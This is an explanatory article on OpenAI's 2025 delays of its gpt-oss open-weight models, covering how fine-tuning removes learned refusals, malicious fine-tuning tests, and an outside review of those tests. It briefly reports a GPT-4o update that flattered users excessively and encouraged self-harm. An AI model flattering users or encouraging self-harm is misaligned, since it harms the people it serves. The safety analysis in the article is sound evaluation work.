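# OpenAI's 2025 delays of its open-weight model for additional safety tests

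## Why releasing a model's weights cannot be undone

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed the release of an open-weight language model, meaning one whose learned numbers, or weights, anyone may download, run and alter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the June postponement to a research advance and the July one to a need for more safety tests. OpenAI published the model on 5 August 2025 as gpt-oss, in two sizes, the larger gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), they were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Alongside them, OpenAI released a study in which its staff had trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

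Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot fix the copies other people have downloaded, whereas a company can usually fix software it shipped too early. Tests can therefore change those copies only if they are done before the release.

### Weights, training and refusals

Almost everything a language model can do depends on its weights, which are numbers stored in a file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the two models and their safety tests, lists 116.8 billion weights for the larger model, in a file of 60.8 GiB (about 65 gigabytes). OpenAI compressed the weights so that this model fits on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs as little as 16 gigabytes, so a good laptop can run it. OpenAI released the weights by placing the files on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models.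 An open-weight release need not include the training data or training code, so the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts only some open-weight models as open source.

Developers set a model's weights in stages. During pre-training, the model learns patterns from text, which for gpt-oss amounted to trillions of word fragments. Post-training then refines its skills and behaviour. OpenAI began post-training gpt-oss with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, and the training software adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely.

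During post-training, OpenAI taught gpt-oss to refuse certain requests, such as those for illicit advice, and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal. This learned behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry.

Anyone who has a model's weights can keep training them. This fine-tuning is one of the main attractions of open weights because it lets people adapt a model to a neglected language or a specialised profession, but it also weakens the model's refusals. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that defences can at most make this onerous. Tse, Galeev and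 colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets has also eroded safeguards by accident.

OpenAI also filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the pre-training data, in the hope that an attacker could not uncover knowledge the model never acquired. Casper and colleagues report that some filtering efforts have sharply reduced what models know about dangerous biology, but that the filtering applied to gpt-oss was ineffective.

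### Models on a company's servers and models on everyone else's

OpenAI has kept most of its language models on its own computers. Customers send requests through ChatGPT or an API, which lets other companies' software use the model, and receive text in return. Since every request passes through OpenAI's systems, the company can screen it, watch for patterns of abuse and close abusers' accounts.

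In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with their operations. The company argued that if the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI.

A company that hosts its model can also reverse an update. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. After its release, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. It could publish a corrected version, but only people who chose to install it would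 get the correction. It could take the files down, but people who already have the weights can pass them on by other routes, as the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, has pointed out. A filter that OpenAI supplies with a downloadable model works only as long as the person running the model leaves it on.

Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. This is the best general argument for delay. A company that waits a month loses that time but can still release the model or keep it closed. If it releases a month too early, it may lose the chance to act on what it would have learned by waiting.

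The contrast with hosted models can be overstated, because they are vulnerable to jailbreaks too, and some companies let customers fine-tune them, which opens another way round the safeguards. Open weights also have benefits that hosting cannot match. Researchers can examine a model's internals and check its developer's claims, and organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models require so much computing power and expertise that the danger of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors, but they acknowledge that one capable group can modify a model and share the result with everybody else.

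### GPT-2 and the retreat behind the API

OpenAI had faced the question once before, with GPT-2, a far smaller model that it released in stages in 2019. It published versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, so that it and outside researchers could look for misuse before the next release. When OpenAI published the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse, although one research partner had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda.

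Staging put the less capable versions out first, when a mistake would do less harm, but each release was still irreversible. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI offered access through an API instead of publishing the weights, partly to earn money and partly because it could not adjust access to a published model that turned out to have harmful uses. It continued to publish the weights of other kinds of systems, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which relates images to text. It published no further open-weight language model until gpt-oss, whose larger version has more than 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

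### The Preparedness Framework in 2025

By then OpenAI had a written policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, for deciding when a model is too dangerous to deploy without special protection. The second edition, dated 15 April 2025, was in force during the delays. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI handles fraud, harassment and most everyday misuse under other policies.

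The framework has three tracked categories, each with two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention |
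| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Speeds up research as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

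Under the framework, OpenAI may still release a model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity if safeguards first "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It might conclude that they do because the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, because monitoring catches abusers in time, or because only trustworthy people have access. Once anyone can download the weights, OpenAI can no longer monitor use or restrict access, and fine-tuning undermines the model's own resistance to misuse. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a hosted product, as High in biology and deployed it with safeguards. But for an open-weight model, a High rating would come close to a prohibition, unless OpenAI found a protection that still worked after other people had the weights.

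Tse and colleagues would go further and lower the warning level itself for open weights, because no later safeguard can make up for an error after release. The 2025 framework uses the same thresholds for open and closed models.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body of OpenAI leaders. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory work or testing by outsiders. It advises OpenAI's leadership, meaning Altman, as chief executive, or someone he designates. Leadership appoints the SAG's members, makes the final decision on whether to release the model or wait, and may act without the SAG. A board committee can review that decision, and the board itself can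 reverse it.

OpenAI concedes in the framework that any one round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. It promises to follow these developments and reassess as needed. If a reassessment is worrying, OpenAI can add restrictions to a model it hosts, but it can only issue a warning about one that people have already downloaded.

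### Absolute and marginal risk

The High threshold measures absolute risk, the danger a model poses in itself. In biology, the baseline is the tools available in 2021, so a model's measured risk does not fall when competitors release something similar. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies.

A model might give a novice dangerous help yet add almost no risk, because an equally helpful model is already free to download. OpenAI allows for this in its framework, under which it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, disclose it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

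In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the OpenAI study that accompanied gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that they gave more weight than in earlier releases to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that of existing technology, because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. This is reasonable, since withholding a model protects nobody from an attacker who can download an equally capable one. But if several developers reason this way, each can release a model slightly more capable than the last and truthfully report a small added risk while the total keeps growing. A fixed limit on absolute risk prevents this, so it is safer to use the marginal comparison alongside such a limit than in place of it.

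### Testing the model an attacker would build

Wallace and colleagues identify a flaw in how developers had usually assessed open-weight models. Developers measured how often the version they were about to publish refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker would use a version with the refusals removed and perhaps with extra training in a dangerous subject.

OpenAI had taken this position publicly well before the delays. In a comment dated 27 March 2024, responding to the NTIA's request for views on powerful models with widely available weights, it wrote that a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. It added that it already did some testing of this kind in its work on biological risk. Because developers of open models may be unable to rely on safeguards, OpenAI suggested that the remedy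 for a truly dangerous model might lie outside the model, for example in better screening of synthetic DNA orders or early access for operators of critical infrastructure.

OpenAI proposed assessments for catastrophic risk only for models that cost something like hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, and argued against expecting them for much cheaper ones. It is doubtful that gpt-oss cost that much. Its larger version took 2.1 million hours of computation on Nvidia's H100 processors, which comes to millions of dollars at rental prices of a few dollars an hour, though research and staff would add to the total. OpenAI nevertheless reprinted the passage on malicious modification in the August 2025 model card, as one of its "longstanding views", to explain why it had fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes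 deliberate retraining for harm, before release, among the priorities for open-weight models.

The April 2025 framework contains the same idea. Under it, tests should use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what an adversary could extract, and should reflect the access that adversary will have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". When Altman asked for more time on 11 July 2025, fine-tuning tests had been part of OpenAI's public position for fifteen months and of its safety policy for almost three months. Neither document specified how much fine-tuning was enough or how long before a release it had to be finished.

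## The two postponements and the reasons given, March to July 2025

On 31 March 2025, OpenAI promised to release the model, about two weeks before it published the framework that called for fine-tuning tests on open weights. It was under pressure from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had released the weights of R1 in January. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. According to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* (2025), DeepSeek had developed R1 without the most expensive Nvidia chips, US share prices fell, and anyone could download a model as good as the best in ChatGPT.

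At the end of that month, Altman took questions on Reddit, and a participant asked whether DeepSeek had changed his plans. Fortune (2025) reported that he praised the model and said OpenAI would keep making better ones but would have "less of a lead" than before. Asked about releasing weights, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, according to a copy of his reply on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that the matter was not its highest priority.

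Two months later, Altman announced the plan on X. In *Open model feedback*, a web page inviting developers' suggestions, OpenAI promised to release the model "in the coming months". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch its first ‘open-weights’ model since 2019* (2025), the model would be able to reason, much like o3-mini, a small model OpenAI already offered. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* reported Altman as saying that OpenAI still had decisions to make and would consult developers, first in San Francisco and then in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

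DeepSeek was probably only part of the reason. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that customers wanted to fine-tune models for specialized tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, heard similar explanations from people in the industry. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the data company Databricks, said OpenAI would lose influence among developers if it stayed out of open models. He expected a model that was large but not too large, because OpenAI could not release one that competed with its paid models.

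OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, made a public case for the release on the day of the announcement. He wrote that open models would spread "democratic AI", but also that closed models had safeguards that prevented misuse. Rao thought OpenAI still considered open models dangerous but needed the developers who used them.

### Reports of shortened safety tests

On 11 April, eleven days after the promise, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety tests from months to days. The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (TechBriefly, 2025), which attributed the hurry partly to competition from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. Testers had spent six months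 on GPT-4 but had only days for o3, a new reasoning model, according to *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* (The Decoder). One person involved in testing o3 called the rush "reckless", in a remark that Outsource Accelerator reprinted.

These outlets all relied on the Financial Times, so they do not independently confirm its report. The newspaper's sources on the testing time were anonymous. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had made testing more efficient through automation, and said it still evaluated its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

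The most important part of the report for an open-weight release concerned fine-tuning. OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. The Financial Times found that it had done so only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for any newer model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that the company might be underestimating the worst risks by skipping such tests on its most advanced models. The gap mattered for the planned release because the press was describing the new model by comparison with o3-mini.

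Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said nobody had set a standard for procedures such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. A former technical employee had also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model still in development. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions.

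In the framework it published on 15 April, OpenAI argued that it was now releasing models so often that it needed automated tests to keep pace, with occasional deeper studies to check those tests. This approach is easier to defend for hosted models than for open-weight ones.

Adler also complained that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). His complaint fits the general rule, since OpenAI says in a footnote that a model fine-tuned from one already judged below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. But the framework still called for fine-tuning tests where OpenAI planned to release the weights, as it had just promised to do. Critics were saying at the time that OpenAI had not run such tests on its recent models.

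### The June postponement

At a hearing on AI competitiveness on 8 May, a senator asked Altman about Chinese open models such as DeepSeek. According to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press, he replied that OpenAI wanted people to build on American technology, so it would release an open model "this summer" that it believed would be "the leading model". OpenAI was aiming for early summer, and The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* gives the original target as the end of June.

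Altman gave up that target on 10 June, telling people in a post on X to expect the model "later this summer but not June". He wrote that OpenAI's researchers had done "something unexpected and quite amazing", which would be well worth the wait but needed a bit longer. He mentioned no safety concern. A month later, BGR observed that he had still not explained what the researchers had done. Some outlets date the June and July posts a day later because of time zones.

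Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* suggested that a short delay could be worthwhile if it gave OpenAI an edge over developers such as Mistral, DeepSeek and Google. Altman gave a similar reason for waiting, which was to release a better model. The new schedule was also still within the period he had promised the Senate, which was any time that summer.

The June postponement therefore does not count as a safety delay. It may have made a later safety delay more likely, because a late change to a model can make earlier test results out of date and leave testers less time with the final version, but Altman did not connect the two postponements.

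### The July postponement

In early July, the technology site The Verge reported that the model could appear "as soon as next week" on Hugging Face, Microsoft's Azure and other cloud services. Its sources described the model as "similar to o3 mini" (quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s open language model is imminent*). OpenAI had been demonstrating it to developers and researchers for months.

On Friday 11 July, Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week but was delaying it because it needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". He set no new date and said that OpenAI did not yet know how long the work would take. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned launch week of 14 July. Those three weeks are the only part of the summer's delay that OpenAI attributed to safety.

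The word "additional" implies that OpenAI had already run some safety tests. Since it planned to launch the model within days, it had presumably finished testing, or believed it had. So either OpenAI learned something that week or it decided that those tests were not enough.

Altman probably used "high-risk areas" to mean subjects in which the model might help someone cause severe harm. He most likely had biology and cybersecurity in mind, because OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments covered those areas, according to METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and later reviewed the method. But Altman named neither, and he did not say that the model had come close to the High threshold in any category.

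He justified the caution by saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". This was also true in March, so it does not explain why OpenAI realized only days before the launch that it needed more time.

Altman also wrote, "This is new for us and we want to get it right." This was partly true, since GPT-2 had been far less capable and OpenAI had never put an open-weight language model through its Preparedness Framework. But the company's 2024 comment to the US government shows that it already knew about the danger. Given its inexperience, it could plausibly have allowed too little time for the tests, but it had known since March that it would need them.

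On the same day, Aidan Clark, who led the open-weight project, called the model's capabilities "phenomenal" but said that OpenAI had a high bar for an open model and needed more time to produce a release it could be proud of, according to ActuIA. He added that "this one can't be deprecated", or retired, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

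Clark supported Altman's point about irreversibility and denied that weak performance was the problem. But his standard, a model the team could be proud of, was broader than safety. Unreliable answers or faulty software might also lead a team to hold a model back.

### What Altman and Clark did not disclose

Neither man said which areas OpenAI wanted to review, which tests remained, or whether a particular finding had prompted the delay. Their statements fit several explanations. A test might have produced a worrying result, in which case OpenAI's process had caught a possible danger in time. OpenAI might have come within days of launch without finishing the fine-tuning tests that its own policy recommended. Or a reviewer might have found weaknesses in tests that OpenAI had thought complete.

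OpenAI could largely decide for itself how much to disclose. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo complained that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do. At the Senate hearing, Altman had said that a heavy-handed system of government approval before release would be "disastrous", but that self-regulation alone was not enough.

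In July 2025, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had found a danger or was only checking for one. A company has reasons to be discreet about an unfinished test, since the result may turn out to be wrong and a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker. But OpenAI could have named the general area of risk it was testing without revealing much. It did so in August 2026, when it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model and was expanding its safety tests (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

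### Other explanations for the July postponement

Some commentators suspected that OpenAI had commercial reasons for waiting. But a motive that it had already had for months does not explain why it decided on 11 July to postpone a launch planned for mid-July.

Competition from China fits the date best, since the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its open-weight Kimi K2 model on the day of Altman's announcement. Gizmodo (2025) reported speculation that OpenAI feared being outshone, but noted that the company had not confirmed this. In *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, a South China Morning Post article, Phillips presented the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep pace with Chinese open models. The newspaper's owner, Alibaba, makes some of those models, and Phillips quoted no reason for the delay other than Altman's.

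Kimi K2 competed less directly with OpenAI's model than the timing suggests, because it has about a trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and needs far more hardware. Willison (2025) counted eight more Chinese open-weight models released between 21 and 31 July by Alibaba's Qwen team and Z.ai. Without the delay, OpenAI would have launched before all eight.

On 30 July, Willison speculated that OpenAI might be waiting partly because it wanted its model to be notably better than the models on his list. Most of those came out after 11 July, so they could not have caused the delay, though they might have given OpenAI a reason to prolong it.

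Competition had earlier made Altman want to release an open model sooner. In October 2022 he wrote to OpenAI's board that he would like to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own hardware. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", referring to the developer Stability AI. The email became public in a 2026 court case between Elon Musk and Altman, and Willison (2026) reprinted it.

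OpenAI might also have wanted time to improve the model itself. ActuIA suggested that the delay could help the model compete with open reasoning models such as R1 and Mistral's Magistral. Altman had promised senators the leading open model, and The Verge's sources had compared this one with o3-mini, which OpenAI had offered since before the March announcement. The evidence against this explanation is Clark's praise of the model's capabilities, though he had an obvious interest in praising it.

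Altman's conduct in June counts slightly against the idea that the safety explanation in July was a cover for taking more time to improve the model. In June he said publicly that he was delaying the model to make it better, and he could have given the same reason again in July. Instead he admitted that OpenAI had more safety work to do on a model it had been about to release. However, a second delay for research might have suggested that the project was in trouble, and few people would criticise a company for being careful.

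OpenAI may also have wanted to release the model closer to GPT-5, its next main model. In June, Tom's Guide said GPT-5 was likely to appear in July. OpenAI launched it on 7 August, two days after gpt-oss. The commercial motive is plausible, because an open model would draw away fewer paying customers if OpenAI was about to offer them something much better. But the only evidence is that the two launches were close together. OpenAI presumably had a good idea of GPT-5's schedule when it chose mid-July for the open-weight model, so this explanation works only if that schedule changed at the last moment.

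Safety remains the best-supported explanation for the July postponement. Two named people responsible for the model gave it publicly, and it fits OpenAI's written policy and the shortage of fine-tuning tests reported in April. OpenAI may also have had other motives. Because both men were speaking for their employer, the strongest confirmation would be evidence of new safety work after 11 July.

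## The outside review, and which work can be dated to the delay

OpenAI did a lot of safety work on gpt-oss beyond its routine tests, much of it in response to criticism from three outside reviewers. Its published documents give hardly any dates for this work, so readers have to infer how much of it happened after 11 July.

The reviewers were METR; SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people cause biological harm; and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws. OpenAI asked them to examine its method of fine-tuning models for harm, which it called malicious fine-tuning. SecureBio also tested gpt-oss-120b directly.

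OpenAI could instead have asked outsiders to do the malicious fine-tuning, but its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such large experiments. This is a fair reason, because a weak attempt by outsiders could have made the model look safer than it was. But keeping the fine-tuning in-house also left the reviewers dependent on OpenAI's account of its training. Even SecureBio tested a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned.

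### What the reviewers saw and could recommend

According to METR, OpenAI sent the reviewers an early draft of the study, details of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. The reviewers then questioned the study's authors in a one-hour session, according to OpenAI's model card.

o4-mini is a small reasoning model that OpenAI hosts. It was a sensible stand-in, since gpt-oss-120b comes close to its accuracy on general tests. But the material METR lists included no results for gpt-oss itself. The reviewers could criticise the method and its trial run, but not yet the experiment on which OpenAI would base its decision.

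OpenAI also limited what the outside reviewers could recommend. Each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and propose either additional tests or better elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited advice on protective measures. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

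The time limit made it more likely that OpenAI could act on the advice before the release, but it probably ruled out slower studies, such as the laboratory work that the SAG can request.

OpenAI did not ask METR to consider people with more resources than the attacker in its study. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights. The start-up might mean no harm, but its weights could still give an attacker a better starting point than gpt-oss.

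### The recommendations OpenAI adopted

According to the model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as highly urgent. Its advice went to both the SAG and OpenAI's researchers.

METR reports that OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight. The difference probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for a High rating, which OpenAI lists as adopted and METR considers only partly addressed. The eight are five of the seven recommendations on elicitation, two of the six on additional tests and one of the three requests for information. OpenAI did not adopt the one protective measure METR suggested.

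The overall totals are also slightly inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made 5, yet they would have to account for 6 of the 12 urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations before counting them.

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3, which was close to the High threshold, had beaten the human expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR therefore thought ProtocolQA might determine whether a model counted as High.

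In response, OpenAI added biology protocols with deliberate errors, inserted by o3, to the training data for malicious fine-tuning. This let the model practise the skill that ProtocolQA measures. An attacker could do the same, so without this practice the test might have understated the danger. OpenAI also corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' scores and reran all the models.

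ProtocolQA uses published procedures, so a model might have seen them during training, a problem testers call contamination. OpenAI therefore added TroubleshootingBench, a test based on 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online. Twelve specialists with doctorates took the test to provide a baseline.

OpenAI also replaced an outdated version of SecureBio's virology test with the final set of 322 questions. It ran a text-only version too, because gpt-oss cannot process images.

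Another change separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability. A model that refuses a question scores zero even if it could have answered correctly, so OpenAI also published results for a version of gpt-oss-120b trained not to refuse.

In the cybersecurity tests, OpenAI tried stronger scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. With this scaffolding, the model proposed several next steps and chose the best one. OpenAI also checked that it was using the most effective training settings.

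The remaining changes mainly affected how OpenAI reported its work. It explained its expert baselines and plotted how scores changed as a model got more attempts. It also described the resources it assumed an attacker would have, though it left some cost estimates for later. The new training data and the new test matter more because they could have revealed a danger that the original experiments missed.

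### The urgent recommendations OpenAI rejected

OpenAI rejected three recommendations that reviewers had marked as urgent. These recommendations probably came from SecureBio or Kang, since METR reports that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six that METR had marked as urgent.

One was to use best-of-N scaffolding, which selects the best of several attempts, in every test. OpenAI replied that it had already done some of these experiments and expected little further gain. But the only such experiments in its list of changes were in cybersecurity, so they are weaker evidence about biology, where gpt-oss was most capable.

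Another suggestion was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for a High rating, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provided a safety signal no other test did, and that broader changes to the criteria were beyond the scope of this release.

Including ProtocolQA may have made the assessment less cautious, not more. If a model has to beat the experts on every test to count as High, each added test makes that rating harder to reach. o3 had beaten them on the other three biology tests METR mentions, so it might have qualified without ProtocolQA. Adding TroubleshootingBench weakens this objection, because o3 fell short of the experts on that test too.

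The reviewer's last rejected proposal was for OpenAI to measure how well open and closed models would perform when people used them together. A closed model might refuse the most dangerous questions in a project, and an open model could then answer them.

OpenAI replied that its tests mostly used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Closed models already answered these, so there were few gaps to measure. It acknowledged one exception, a set of questions about creating biological threats, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Those questions are closer to real misuse than ordinary laboratory problems, so the comparison might have been worth making for that test alone.

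### The unpublished criteria for a High rating

METR's main remaining complaint in its October 2025 report was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for rating a model High. METR wanted to know, for example, which expert baselines a model would have to exceed and why OpenAI had chosen them.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. On one multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge, every model OpenAI tested beat the specialist at the 80th percentile, but none beat the specialists' consensus answers. OpenAI stated in the model card that it used the 80th-percentile score as an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench, but it did not explain how it would combine the results of different tests.

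OpenAI told METR that it decided holistically, considering test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. METR accepts that this is consistent with the Preparedness Framework. One argument for using judgment is that a fixed formula could give the wrong answer when a test is faulty, as an early version of ProtocolQA was. But relying more on judgment makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has applied the same standard to each model.

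METR raised the matter again after reading the published study. OpenAI then said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registering a threshold means setting it before seeing the results, so that nobody can change it to fit them. But OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them, so METR could not check that pre-registration had prevented such changes.

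METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. When new tests make this difficult, it suggests as a compromise that developers share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its report to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it made one material edit. Its original text mentioned differences between the study's early draft and published version when discussing OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers unpublished drafts confidential.

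The agreement did not stop METR from publishing its criticism. But the edit removed information about the one urgent recommendation METR considered unresolved, and readers cannot tell what OpenAI had changed.

In November 2025, OpenAI published sample terms from its agreements with outside testers. The terms require testers to get written approval before publishing research, and OpenAI says it checks for confidential material and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

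SecureBio has since published stricter rules for its assessments. Developers can ask it to withhold confidential business information but cannot make it remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also discloses whether it received funding.

### Work before and after 11 July

The rival models in OpenAI's comparisons give the best clues to the timing because their release dates are public. SecureBio compared a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b with R1-0528, a version of DeepSeek's R1 released in May 2025, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of model performance. R1-0528 was then the most capable open-weight model available for comparison.

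OpenAI states in the model card that Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio's assessment. Kimi K2 was released on the day of the July postponement, and Qwen 3 Thinking came out later that month.

| Period | Work | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Before the July postponement | OpenAI's researchers consult two sources of hacking challenges for the study | Access dates of 16 May in the study's reference list |
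| Before the July postponement | OpenAI produces at least one maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b, and SecureBio tests it | SecureBio used R1-0528, from May, and finished before Kimi K2 came out on 11 July |
| After the July postponement | OpenAI compares gpt-oss-120b with Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 came out on the day of the announcement |
| After the July postponement | OpenAI compares gpt-oss-120b with Qwen 3 Thinking | Qwen 3 Thinking came out in late July |
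| After the July postponement | OpenAI's researchers are still working on the text of the study | An access date of 1 August in its reference list |
| Undated | OpenAI fine-tunes o4-mini and drafts the study, and the reviewers give their advice | None |
| Undated | OpenAI adds the new training data and TroubleshootingBench, updates the virology test and completes the final fine-tuning | The model card, published on 5 August, includes the results |
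| Undated | The SAG concludes that the fine-tuned model is below High | The model card reports the conclusion |

By 11 July, OpenAI had done at least some malicious fine-tuning of the model, and SecureBio, an outside organisation, had tested the result. This rules out the most damaging explanation for the postponement, that OpenAI had been about to launch without any fine-tuning tests. However, OpenAI may not have finished this work.

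The only tests that certainly date from the delay are the comparisons with Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI ran these tests of marginal risk itself, partly because of doubts about the web-browsing software in the earlier comparison with R1-0528. If OpenAI had launched in the week of 14 July, it would have had only days to test Kimi K2 and could not have tested Qwen 3 Thinking.

But these are probably not the "additional safety tests" Altman meant, because on 11 July Kimi K2 had only just appeared and Qwen 3 Thinking was not yet available. The changes that followed the outside review are better candidates, because they included new tests in biology and cybersecurity, the most likely "high-risk areas".

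No published source gives a date for the review. OpenAI says only that it took several weeks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) covers its evaluation of GPT-5 but does not mention the gpt-oss review.

The limit of 14 business days fits both the July postponement and the earlier schedule. Counted from Monday 14 July, it ends on 31 July, five days before the release. If the advice had arrived by Friday 20 June, OpenAI would also have had the full 14 business days before the planned launch week, allowing for the Independence Day holiday.

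METR reports that OpenAI ran its malicious fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of the reviewers' advice, which suggests that the reviewers gave it in the earlier period. If this is true of all those experiments, the advice must have come before SecureBio tested a fine-tuned version, and so before 11 July.

However, OpenAI says the advice led to changes in the "final" fine-tuning. That wording allows for an earlier round of fine-tuning, which could have produced the model SecureBio tested. If so, some or all of the review might have taken place during the delay.

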